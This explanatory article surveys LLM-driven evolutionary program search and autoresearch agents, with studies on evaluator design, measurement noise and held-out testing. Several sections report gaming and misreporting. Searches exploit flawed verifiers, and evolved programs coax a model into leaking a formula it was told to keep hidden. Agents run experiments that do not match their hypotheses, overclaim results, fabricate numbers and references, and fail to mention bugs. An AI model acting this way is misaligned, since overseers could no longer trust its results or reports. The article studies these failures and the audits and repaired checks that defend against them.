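Unlike a proof, which is either valid or invalid, a way of packing circles or scheduling jobs can be slightly better than the previous one. An evaluator's scores can therefore guide which candidates the generator tries to improve. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, works this way. It set the record for 128 overlapping triangles that GPT-5.4 Pro later beat in HorizonMath. Its candidates are always programs, even when the goal is a geometric arrangement.

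### The evolutionary loop

A user supplies a short seed program, an evaluator and a prompt that describes the problem. The system then works in five steps:

1. The evaluator runs the seed program, and the system stores the program and its score in a database.
2. The system picks a parent from the database, favouring high scores, and often a few other programs as inspiration.
3. A language model reads these programs and writes a change to the parent.
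4. The evaluator runs the changed program under a time limit and scores it.
5. The system stores the new program with its score and returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, but OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve are open systems with a similar design. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact rule for choosing a parent. A program's chance of being chosen is proportional to 1/r, where r is its rank, so among five programs the best has a 44% chance and the worst 9%. In 20% to 50% of steps, CodeEvolve instead picks a parent at random and has a model rewrite the prompt, which encourages new approaches.

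If the system always improved the current best program, the database would soon fill with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve and CodeEvolve both use two techniques to prevent this. One is to divide the programs into islands, which are populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange good programs. In CodeEvolve's default setting, the islands form a ring, and each island sends copies only to its two neighbours and never sends its best program.

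The other technique, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into cells by features such as running time and keeps the best program in each cell. A slow program that scores 90 therefore can't displace a fast one that scores 80. The fast program may contain an idea that later proves more useful.

### What changed from FunSearch

AlphaEvolve's predecessor was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks for many points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, compare the two systems:

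| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Model calls | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Better models give better results |
| Prompt | Previous programs | Previous programs, context and feedback |
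| Scores | One | Several at once |

Both systems search for programs because good mathematical objects often have short descriptions. Suppose the goal is a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or loops of four links. Ordinary local search adds or removes one link at a time and can get stuck on an irregular network that no single change improves. The best network is highly symmetrical, and a few lines of code can generate it. Most irregular networks can't be generated by a short program, so a search through short programs rarely produces them.

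### Search mode

A call to a language model takes far more computing than adding a link to a network and counting the result. When scoring needs little computing, a conventional search can test so many candidates that it beats a language model proposing them one at a time.

AlphaEvolve's "search mode" avoids this disadvantage by having the model write a search method instead of an object. The evaluator runs each method for a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, and scores it by the best object it finds. If the method tests 10,000 objects a second, one model call leads to a million tests. Each new method starts from the best object so far. Early methods tend to explore broadly and later ones to make fine adjustments, so the final result may come from a series of programs, none of which could have produced it alone.

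The programs from search mode are often hard to understand, although mathematicians can still study the object they find. Georgiev and colleagues use a "generalizer mode" when they want a general rule. In this mode, one program must solve the problem for many sizes. They tried this on a tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those grids. One of its programs was optimal for only some of the other sizes, because they had not scored it on those.

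### Results on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, usually with at most a few hours of preparation for each. It matched the best known result on most of them, beat it on several and fell short on others. The table gives examples of each outcome.

| Problem | Goal | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
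| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | More | 592 | 593 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes | Smaller | 2.9121 | 2.8945 |
| Points on a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle | More | 110 | 112 |
| Energy of 306 electric charges on a sphere | Smaller | 43,862.56978 | 43,862.56978 |
| Length of a sequence of +1s and −1s with discrepancy 2 | Longer | 1,160 | 380 |

In the last problem, for every d, the running total of terms d, 2d, 3d and so on must never go above 2 or below −2.

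Each of these results answers only part of a question. An arrangement of 593 spheres proves that at least 593 fit, but AlphaEvolve cannot prove that 594 don't fit. It also searched for counterexamples to several well-known conjectures and found none.

A score at finite sizes can also mislead when the question is about what happens as sizes grow. In one problem, AlphaEvolve's sets appeared to beat a known growth rate when the primes were around a billion. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the relatively small size of the sets and would disappear as the primes grew.

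Sometimes the search results exposed researchers' mistakes. For an inequality about the roots of polynomials, the researchers believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants worked and used AlphaEvolve to confirm this. The polynomials it returned suggested that more pairs worked. The researchers had overlooked the effect of requiring the roots to add up to zero. They then proposed two new inequalities, which the mathematician Tang later proved.

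AlphaEvolve's records may not last, since people can use them as starting points. The system raised a bound on sums and differences of sets from 1.14465 to 1.1584. Mathematicians then reached 1.173077 with methods closer to those that produced the original bound.

### Models, threads and expert hints

Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong language model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On a fairly simple problem about how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls. If the calls were of similar length, its total cost would be 7–13% of the strong model's. The cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run the cheap model many times, which cost a few dollars in total.

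On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. But using only strong models sometimes worked less well than occasionally including a cheap one. The researchers suggest that a weaker model adds variety, even though its ideas are worse on average.

Using more parallel threads made the search faster but raised its total cost. Runs with 20 threads passed the published bound much sooner than runs with two. But each thread makes its own model calls, and the time saved was too small to offset the extra calls. A researcher in no hurry spends less by running fewer threads for longer.

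Hints could matter more than either choice. AlphaEvolve's ±1 sequences reached length 200 without help. When the researchers suggested trying functions that are multiplicative (the value at a product is the product of the values) or nearly so, the sequences reached length 380 in the same time. Another problem was to leave out as many of the q² points of a finite plane as possible while keeping a certain property. Without hints, the number left out grew only in proportion to q log q. When the researchers told AlphaEvolve only that leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, it eventually found several ways to do it.

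Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. Its results therefore reflect its users' expertise as well as the system itself, and they don't show how well it would do for someone who knows little about the subject.

### From a program to a Lean proof

A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small such a set can be. In the finite version, the coordinates are the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, and arithmetic wraps around at p, as on a clock. Three-dimensional space then has p³ points, and each line has p.

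Georgiev and colleagues used generalizer mode and scored each program on many large primes. One of the results works for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Let g = (p − 1)/4, and call a number a square if it is the square of some number in this arithmetic. The main part of the set contains every point (x, y, z) for which both

y + z + x² + g and y − z + x² + g

are squares.

It contains the lines it needs because anyone can complete the square. Take a direction in which y grows by a and z by b whenever x grows by 1. Along such a line, both expressions are quadratics in x, and the choice of starting point fixes their constant terms. With the right starting point, they become

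(x + (a + b)/2)² and (x + (a − b)/2)².

Both are squares at every x, so the whole line lies in the set. This covers every direction in which x changes. AlphaEvolve's construction covers all but one of the remaining directions with a similar set in the plane x = 0, and adds a single line for the last one.

The total size is p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8. For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the 125 points, and listing them by hand confirms this count. The best previous bound had the same two leading terms but had an error term that could grow in proportion to p, so the improvement is small.

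The check became stronger in three stages. AlphaEvolve's evaluator measured the size of the set for the primes it tried. Deep Think then derived a formula for the size and gave a proof for all suitable primes, and the researchers compared such formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. Finally, AlphaProof translated the written proof for one of the three-dimensional constructions into Lean.

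The last stage worked only because the proof was elementary and Lean's library already contained what it needed. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too advanced for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the mathematicians checked the proof themselves.

### Good scores for bad answers

Verifier exploitation occurs when a candidate scores well through a flaw in the check rather than by doing the task. Georgiev and colleagues encountered this repeatedly. A common cause was that the evaluator tested a condition only at separate points, when the condition needed to hold everywhere.

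Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function (x − 0.5)(x − 0.6) passes because it is zero at 0.5 and 0.6 and positive at the other nine points, but at 0.55 it is −0.0025. If functions that dip below zero score better, a search will produce dips that fit between the test points. A finer grid makes the dips narrower but doesn't rule them out.

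A flaw in the evaluator's numerical integration ruined the results on the first problem the researchers tried. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator used samples to estimate areas under the function's graph. The search always ended with highly irregular functions whose estimates were badly wrong, which gave them impossibly high scores.

In another case, the evaluator's numbers were accurate but its geometry was wrong. The problem was to find the fewest triangles a network can contain when it has a given share of all possible links. The answer is a known curve made of arcs that bulge upwards. AlphaEvolve had to return 100 networks, which the evaluator plotted as points and joined with straight lines. A smaller area under the lines earned a better score. But a straight line between two points on the same arc passes below the arc. The search spaced its points so that the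 lines cut off as much of the arcs as possible, which made the area smaller than the true minimum.

Georgiev and colleagues also built a guessing game in which AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden function. A program could pay to question a cheap language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. Certain wordings of the question sometimes led the model to repeat the whole formula, and the best programs soon specialised in getting the formula out of it quickly.

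### Why selection favours false scores

A flaw that almost never affects a random candidate can still decide the result of a search. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits a flaw and gets a higher score than any honest candidate could. If the system tests n independent candidates and keeps the highest score, the formula for repeated sampling now gives the chance that the winner is false:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

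| Candidates tested | Chance that the winner is false |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% |

With a pass-or-fail test suite, extra draws did not change the reliability of the first accepted program. Here, extra draws steadily make the selected program less reliable, because the system keeps looking for a higher score after it has found genuinely good candidates. Random noise in a score causes a milder version of the same problem.

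Evolution speeds this up because false candidates become parents. Under CodeEvolve's ranking rule, a false program at the top of a population of five is the next parent 44% of the time. If a child keeps the flaw and takes second place, the chance that the next parent is false rises to 66%, and a third such program in third place raises it to 80%. Evolution can also reach a flaw in the verifier gradually, since a program that exploits it slightly scores slightly better.

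Search mode adds even more tests. If a flaw affects one random object in a billion, a method that tries a million objects per run would find it after about a thousand runs. A method that climbs towards higher scores could find it much sooner.

### Repairing the evaluator

For the triangle problem, Georgiev and colleagues changed the evaluator so that it assumes only what follows from each network. Removing links can't create triangles, so the curve to the left of a point is no higher than the point. Adding links raises the share of triangles at most three times as fast as the share of links, so to the right the curve stays below a line of slope 3. The evaluator now measures the area under these lines, which is never less than the true area. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

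Another repair is to allow only candidates that the evaluator can handle exactly. For a problem about points lying on lines, where rounding could make a point near a line count as being on it, the researchers required whole-number coordinates and rational slopes. This excludes some valid arrangements, but the evaluator can count the rest without error. For the integration problem, they would now allow only step functions with fixed steps, whose areas are easy to compute.

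Exact checks can be too slow to run on every candidate, so a system can use a fast evaluator during the search and a stricter one on the results. In a problem about polynomials on a circle, Georgiev and colleagues sampled a limited number of points during the search and checked the final polynomials on a finer grid. For the touching spheres, they accepted tiny overlaps only when a mathematical argument could turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one.

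In the guessing game, the researchers restricted the cheap model to answering "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the model often answered harder questions wrongly, so the programs were less reliable than they had hoped.

The false triangle score was easy to notice because mathematicians already knew the minimum. On an open problem, a false score can look like a new record. Designers can therefore test an evaluator first on a problem with a known optimum. If the search appears to beat that optimum, the evaluator has an error.

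### Evolution against simpler searches

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested whether evolutionary search improves on much simpler methods. The simplest baseline is repeated sampling, which here keeps the program with the best score. A sequential version generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran and asks for another batch. Neither baseline uses scores to choose what the model sees.

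Independent sampling and a sequential version were compared with ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models, the same prompts and $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the sequential version did so on six, though ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve placed 593 spheres, while both baselines placed 438 and ShinkaEvolve placed 402. The simple methods therefore did not reproduce all of AlphaEvolve's results, which probably also depended on larger budgets and more expert knowledge.

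The prompt and the formulation of the problem made a larger difference than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles in a square contains expert advice. All three runs with that prompt reached the best packing, but only one of three did with a plain prompt. In another problem, AlphaEvolve and all the tested methods had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, every tested method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the earlier one.

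*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, November 2026) gave every method the same 600,000 tokens, or about four dollars, for each of 40 optimisation problems from AtCoder programming contests. All the methods used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The searches had access to five test cases, and hidden cases determined the final score.

| Search | Programs tested per problem | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
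| Several separate chains of refinement | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve: chains that build on the best program | 41 | 1,542 |
| One long chain of refinement | 36 | 1,458 |
| AIDE: a tree of drafts and improvements | 47 | 1,429 |
| Independent programs, best one kept | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, reimplemented | 27 | 1,402 |

Revising programs after feedback improved scores, but keeping an archive of earlier programs did not. Separate chains of revisions scored 133 points higher than independent programs and 158 points higher than ShinkaEvolve, which uses an archive. Archived programs filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt, so it used about 22,000 tokens per tested program, compared with 11,000 in the separate chains. Token use was only part of the problem, because ShinkaEvolve with twice the tokens tested 47 programs and still scored 108 points below FlashEvolve in a related comparison.

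Xu and colleagues wrote their own version of ShinkaEvolve, which may not perform exactly like the original, and its score was still rising at the larger budget. On a second benchmark and on ten contests held after Claude's knowledge cutoff, FlashEvolve again beat ShinkaEvolve, but its lead over independent programs was too small to be clear.

### Why CodeEvolve's ablations disagree

Assumpção and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with CodeEvolve. They compared the full system with a simpler form of evolution and with repeated prompting from the seed program, three runs each, using the small open model Qwen3-Coder-30B. In packing 32 circles into a square, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's score. For 26 circles, the simpler evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations to catch up. Removing MAP-Elites or the exchange between islands also left the system below AlphaEvolve's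 score for 32 circles.

| Study | Model | Budget per problem | Programs in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gideoni and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 | $20 | 500–800 generations of ShinkaEvolve |
| Xu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 600,000 tokens, about $4 | 26–96 |
| Assumpção and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | $2–27 for the best runs | About 750–2,800 on three problems |

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. The CodeEvolve ablations compare results after equal numbers of evaluations, regardless of prompt length, whereas Xu and colleagues counted every token. Showing the model two or three other programs can therefore improve results for a given number of evaluations and still be a poor use of tokens.

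The strength of the model probably matters too. The best of three ShinkaEvolve runs with Qwen packed 26 circles with radii adding up to 2.6155. Independent samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 2.632 without evolution. CodeEvolve with Qwen reached 2.63598, the same as ShinkaEvolve with Gemini. A good evolutionary system may therefore make up for a weak model, but it may add less to a strong one. The prompts and budgets differed, so this comparison across studies is only suggestive.

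The number of programs is another likely factor. An archive with ten islands has few programs to choose from after the search has produced only 27, but it may help after 2,000. This can't be the whole explanation, because ShinkaEvolve ran for hundreds of generations in Gideoni and colleagues' tests and still had no clear advantage.

The CodeEvolve ablation compares versions by whether they beat AlphaEvolve's score, which makes small differences look decisive. For 32 circles, CodeEvolve's best packing was about 0.06% better than AlphaEvolve's. That is enough for a mathematical record but would hardly matter in most engineering.

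Designers should therefore improve the problem's formulation first. If they have a strong model and tests that use few resources, they should then start with several separate chains of refinement. An archive is worth trying when each evaluation uses far more resources than a long prompt, or when a weaker model has stopped making progress.

### Production and systems research

Google DeepMind's 2025 report on AlphaEvolve gives several results from the company's own operations. A scheduling rule for its data centres recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Making one operation in Gemini 23% faster cut the model's training time by 1%. The company reported these figures for private systems, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements.

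Results from academic systems research are easier for others to check. Audrey Cheng and colleagues used OpenEvolve on problems such as cloud scheduling and database transactions. They reported in *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) that some of its algorithms ran up to five times faster than the best human designs or halved costs. These gains come from benchmarks and simulations, so they still need to be tested under real workloads.

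People have also applied the idea to the search agent itself. In a 2026 project called AIDE², a stronger model rewrote a programming agent over 85 rounds. Xu and colleagues report that the agent's score on ten AtCoder problems rose from 1,536 to 1,790, with the same limit of five dollars per problem. That limit excludes the cost of the rewriting, which took about eight days.

A bin-packing test by Assumpção and colleagues shows that a gain can depend heavily on the workload. Items arrive one at a time, and the program must place each in a bin without knowing what comes next. With 10,000 items and bins of capacity 500, CodeEvolve's best program used 0.20% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 0.61% for an earlier system called EoH. With bins of capacity 100, CodeEvolve's figure was 3.22% and EoH's was still 0.61%, so a company that tested only the larger bins would have chosen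 the worse program for the smaller ones.

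## Autoresearch and experiments judged by measurement

An agent that judges its experiments by measurement can mistake a lucky run for a better idea when the measurements vary between runs. Training a neural network gives a slightly different result each time because it involves random choices, and a program takes longer to run when the computer is busy with other work. AlphaEvolve's evaluator doesn't have this problem when it counts the points in a set, because the count is the same every time.

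### One file, one score, five minutes

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released autoresearch, an open project in which a coding agent tries to improve how a small language model learns. The project has three main files. The agent edits `train.py`, which contains the model and the training procedure. It is told not to edit `prepare.py`, which prepares the data and computes the score. A person writes the agent's instructions in `program.md`.

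The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better. The measure doesn't depend on how a model splits text into words or fragments, so the agent can fairly compare models with different vocabularies.

Each experiment has five steps:

1. The agent changes `train.py` and saves the new version in Git, a program that tracks versions of code.
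2. The new code trains a model for exactly five minutes.
3. The protected evaluation code computes the score.
4. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version.
5. The agent logs the result and starts again without waiting for a person.

The kept changes accumulate on one Git branch, according to Karpathy's announcement, quoted in Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*. The system keeps only the current best version and a log, rather than a population of programs as AlphaEvolve does.

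The five-minute time limit allows about 100 experiments in a night on one graphics processor. It also affects which changes score well. Faster code improves the score by letting the model train on more text in that time, even if the model learns no more from each sentence. A change that helps only after hours of training looks useless.

Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods that automatically search for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older searches were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). Autoresearch does use the old loop of proposing changes, measuring the results and keeping improvements, but its generator is much more flexible.

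Agents can also work this way on open research questions with measurable outcomes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers.

### Why the transfer test counts for more

Over two days, Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved the small model's training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model. The time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to adlrocha's *Auto-research*.

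This second result is better evidence than the improved score on the small model. The agent chose the 20 changes because they scored well there, so some may have been lucky. It never chose a change by its effect on the larger model, and if all the changes had been lucky, there would be no reason to expect them to speed up a different model. The test on the larger model is also more useful, since few people want the best model that five minutes of training can produce.

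The transfer test measures the 20 changes together, so a few of them could still be useless or slightly harmful. Finding those would require removing the changes one at a time from the larger model, and each run takes almost two hours.

Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, reported a 19% gain after 37 overnight experiments on a model trained with company data. A similar test on a larger model or new data would show how much of that gain is real.

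### How a lucky score blocks a real gain

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect at all. Their scores still differ because of random variation, and the agent notices the best one. If the variation follows the usual bell curve, that best score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations better than the true value. The lead grows slowly with the number of attempts:

| Useless changes tried | Average lead of the best one |
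|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations |
| 100 | 2.5 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 3.2 standard deviations |

A keep-or-revert loop would therefore show progress even if every idea were useless. In a random sequence, the second score has a 1/2 chance of being a new record, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. After one baseline run, 700 useless changes would set about six records on average. Karpathy's 20 are well above that, so luck is unlikely to explain all of them, but it could explain some.

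Lucky records also make the agent miss real improvements. Suppose the true score is 1.000 and repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.002. One search might go like this:

| Change | True score | Measured score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1.000 | 1.000 | Becomes the record |
| Useless | 1.000 | 0.995 | Kept |
| Real gain of 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.998 | Reverted |
| Real gain of 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.997 | Reverted |

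The log now shows an improvement of 0.005, but the model is no better than at the start. If the agent had kept both real gains and their effects had added up, the true score would have been 0.995, the same as the false record.

The measured scores in the table are typical. A change with a true score of 0.997 has a 93% chance of beating the original record of 1.000, but a 16% chance of beating the lucky record of 0.995, because it then needs a lucky run too. The loop never measures the record again, so the lucky score stays as the record until something beats it.

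### Repeated runs and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to run each version several times and average the scores. Averaging four runs halves the random variation, and averaging 16 cuts it to a quarter. With the figures above, four runs each of the old and new versions take 40 minutes and put a gain of 0.003 about two standard deviations above zero. A gain of 0.001 needs 32 runs of each version to reach the same level, which takes more than five hours.

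Repeating only the runs that beat the record takes much less time. If 30 of 700 changes do so and the agent runs each one four more times, it adds 120 runs, or ten hours. The agent should then ignore the first score, because it selected the change for that score. In the example, four new runs of the useless change would average about 1.000. Including the lucky run would bring the average down to 0.999, which still looks like an improvement.

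The agent can also remeasure the current best version alongside each new candidate. This doubles the number of runs but keeps a lucky earlier score, or slow drift in the machine's speed, from skewing the comparison. The agent should also require the candidate to win by a minimum margin, because in a single pair of runs a useless change scores better half the time.

A limit on variation can catch faulty measurements as well as lucky ones. *AutoResearch* (2026), which describes a separate system with a similar name, tested this on a program that multiplies two large matrices. The program had to finish within 200 milliseconds, and the standard deviation over ten trials had to stay below 20% of the mean. The first version was fast enough, but its run times varied too much, so the system rejected the result. It then found and corrected an error in the timing, and measured 3.4 milliseconds.

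### Timings on a busy machine

*Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models* (Pirazzini and Lange, 2026) combines several of these remedies. Solving a least-squares problem means finding the values that fit a set of equations as closely as possible when no exact solution exists. Standard programs are designed conservatively because they have to work on almost any input. Pirazzini and Lange used ShinkaEvolve to search for faster programs for particular kinds of input.

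They ran each candidate three times on each of 20 problems, alternating with the starting program. For each pair of runs, they divided the candidate's time by the starting program's time. They used the median of the three ratios so that a single interruption would not spoil the result. If the ratios were 0.80, 0.85 and 1.90, for example, they would use 0.85. Many of these algorithms make random choices, so using the fastest time would have favoured lucky runs. Programmers often use the fastest time because other work on a machine can only slow a program down.

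This procedure took 120 solutions, whereas timing each candidate once on each problem would have taken 20. A search of 200 candidates still took only about three hours on average for a typical set of tasks, and cost around $10 in language model calls.

Even so, the search scores were not reliable enough to pick a final winner. The system evaluated several candidates at once, so they competed for the same machine. When Pirazzini and Lange ran several independent searches and timed the winners again on new problems, the ranking changed more than once. They attribute this to the competition between parallel runs, although the new problems may also have contributed. Parallel evaluation shortens the search, but the best candidates need to be timed again on a less busy machine.

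The researchers measured the reported results with exclusive use of the machine, on problems that were not used in the search. On one group of large problems, the new program was 1.42 times as fast as the best existing one. In another test, they searched on particle-physics data with 100,000 rows and timed the winning program on data with a million rows, where it was twice as fast as the best alternative. A program developed for an error tolerance of one part in 10,000 also worked at looser tolerances, but it failed at one part in a million.

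### Held-out tests

Repeating a run reduces the effect of random variation, but only a held-out test, on data the search has never used, can show whether a program works beyond the examples used to select it. *CVEvolve* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that develops image-processing programs for scientists. The main agent, which writes the code, sees only a description of the held-out files. After each round, a separate agent copies the new program and the files into a temporary workspace, runs the test, records the score and deletes the files.

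One task was to find Bragg peaks, the bright spots that a crystal produces in an X-ray image. The main agent had a single labelled image to work with. Its program's score combined the share of detected spots that were real with the share of real spots detected. The score on that image kept rising until it was nearly perfect. On the held-out image, the score peaked at round 5 and dropped sharply after round 9, as the agent fitted its program more closely to the first image.

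Du and colleagues chose the round-5 program because it scored highest on the held-out image, at 0.788 compared with 0.298 for the baseline. Most of that gain is probably real, but 0.788 is likely to be somewhat too high because they used the same image to select the program. A fair final score would need a third image, preferably from another sample, since they made both images from the same scan.

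The amount of data made a large difference across the four tasks in the study:

| Task | Data for the search | Held-out data | Held-out result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning fluorescence images | About 730 pairs | About 80 pairs | Almost the same error as in the search |
| Finding Bragg peaks | 1 image | 1 image | Best at round 5, much worse after round 9 |
| Separating rings from peaks | 5 images | 2 images | Below the search score, best at round 16 |
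| Matching images from two cameras | 15 pairs | 5 pairs | Noisy, with the lowest error at round 1 |

In the last task, Du and colleagues chose the round-3 program, which had low errors on both sets, rather than rely on the lowest held-out error, because five pairs are too few to trust. A held-out test uses up labelled data that could otherwise guide the search, and a very small one only replaces one noisy score with another.

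*EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) describes a system that evolves programs for ordering hotels in Expedia's search results. In the first attempt, the system could change only the ranking model's training objective. Scores improved on the small dataset used for selection, but a larger held-out set showed that almost all of the gain was noise and the entire search had failed. Giving the language model expert knowledge or more detailed feedback didn't help.

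They then let the system change the whole program, including the input features and the choice of model. All three runs now beat a well-tuned standard method on 60,000 held-out queries, and each cost about ten dollars. Patel and Patel conclude that a search is worthwhile only if the possible improvement is large compared with the noise, and they provide a test to estimate this before spending money on a language model. By the same reasoning, if the possible gains are 0.001 and the noise is 0.002, an agent should first reduce the noise or look for bigger changes.

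### Accurate measurements of the wrong experiment

More runs and more data don't help if the code doesn't match the agent's description of it. The code might train a model without the component being tested, or include test examples in the training data. The program still finishes and returns an accurate score, but the score doesn't measure what the experiment was meant to measure.

If one experiment in ten had a critical defect that gave no sign of failure, a search of 700 experiments would contain about 70 defective ones. Selection would favour any defect that raised the score, as with the flaws in AlphaEvolve's evaluators.

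A bug can also waste hours of an overnight run. One engineer described on O'Reilly how an agent based on autoresearch ran 40 experiments overnight and improved the score by 5.9%, but struggled for four hours with a bug introduced by a linter, a tool that tidies code automatically. The agent never mentioned the problem. The engineer found it by reading the logs after noticing that the scores had stopped improving.

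In other cases the code is correct but the test is too easy. *When Agents Implement Systems* (2026) describes an agent responding to a complaint about a 242-second delay on an 18-part document. The agent rewrote the slow stage to run in parallel and reported that the fix worked, but it had timed the new version only on a smaller document.

These problems are common. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analysed 800 research runs, 100 by each of eight models. The experiment did not match the hypothesis in 52.5% of the runs, and the agent claimed more than its evidence supported in 78.1%. The mismatch rate ranged from 46% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 60% for GPT-5 mini, so choosing a better model would have helped only a little.

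*AIM* (2026) adds an auditor between the experiment and the system's memory. The auditor compares the idea, the code, the score and the execution record. If the solution is trivial, solves the wrong task or exploits the evaluator, the system discards the result and does not learn from it. If the code is valid but tests a different idea, the auditor rewrites the description to match the code and keeps the score. This keeps a good experiment and prevents later attempts from building on an untested idea.

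### ResearchArena: 117 papers and their records

The difference between a plausible result and a sound experiment is even larger when an agent writes a whole paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) introduces ResearchArena, which gives ordinary coding agents brief guidelines and lets them choose an idea, run experiments and write up the results. Three agents each worked on 13 computer science topics three times, producing 117 papers.

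An automatic reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. Human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, averaged 5.42 when weighted by the conference's acceptance rate. But this reviewer was poor at telling good papers from bad ones, recommending acceptance for 76% of the human papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected.

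Zhang and colleagues then gave AI reviewers read-only access to the code and logs, so that they could compare the papers with the evidence but could not alter it. The average scores of all three agents fell. The researchers also inspected every paper themselves and found three main kinds of failure:

| Share of papers with the problem | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
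|---|---|---|---|
| Paper contradicts its own code or results | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| References are false or wrong | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments are too limited | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Agent did not carry out its plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |

The first two rows both count as fabrication. Kimi Code sometimes reported results for methods it had never run. It planned the most experiments, about 13 per paper, and spent the least time, about four hours. Codex planned fewer than six and seldom made anything up, but it often presented its work as a small pilot study. Checking a paper's numbers against its logs would therefore catch much of what was wrong with Kimi Code's papers but very little with Codex's.

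None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference. A lack of computing power didn't seem to be the cause, because Codex's average score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, when it repeated the machine-learning topics on eight much faster processors. Newer models have since overtaken the ones all three agents used, so the percentages are probably out of date.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes invented numbers from misattributed ones, which are real but belong to a different run, method or measure. A program that searches the logs for every number in a paper can find invented numbers, but it would pass misattributed ones because they appear in the logs. To catch those, the program needs a record of which run produced each number and what that run tested.

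### The checks in the Agentic Scientist

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, has built three systems that take research from an idea to a finished paper. The first AI Scientist, in 2024, worked from code templates that people had written for each topic. An independent evaluation by Beel and colleagues found that its papers contained invented numbers and conclusions that the experiments did not support. The second version needed no templates and explored several lines of work in a branching search. One of its papers passed peer review for a conference workshop.

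The third, which Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, describe, adds checks at several stages:

- **Before the search:** one program scores candidates during the search and another can evaluate the winner afterwards. When the system drafts both programs itself, a judge model confirms that they are independent and use separate data.
- **Before each experiment:** one agent writes down a hypothesis, a plan and a list of requirements. A different agent then runs the experiment, so it can't quietly change the hypothesis to fit the result.
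- **After the search:** the system removes parts of the winning program one at a time and can repeat the comparisons with different random numbers.
- **During writing:** the writing agent links each claim to its source. An auditing agent with a read-only copy of the files then looks for numbers or conclusions that the evidence doesn't support.

The list of requirements can rule out solutions that raise the score but defeat the purpose of the study. In one project, the researchers wanted a neural network to learn without backpropagation, the standard training method. An agent could have raised the accuracy by using backpropagation somewhere in the code, so the requirements prohibited it.

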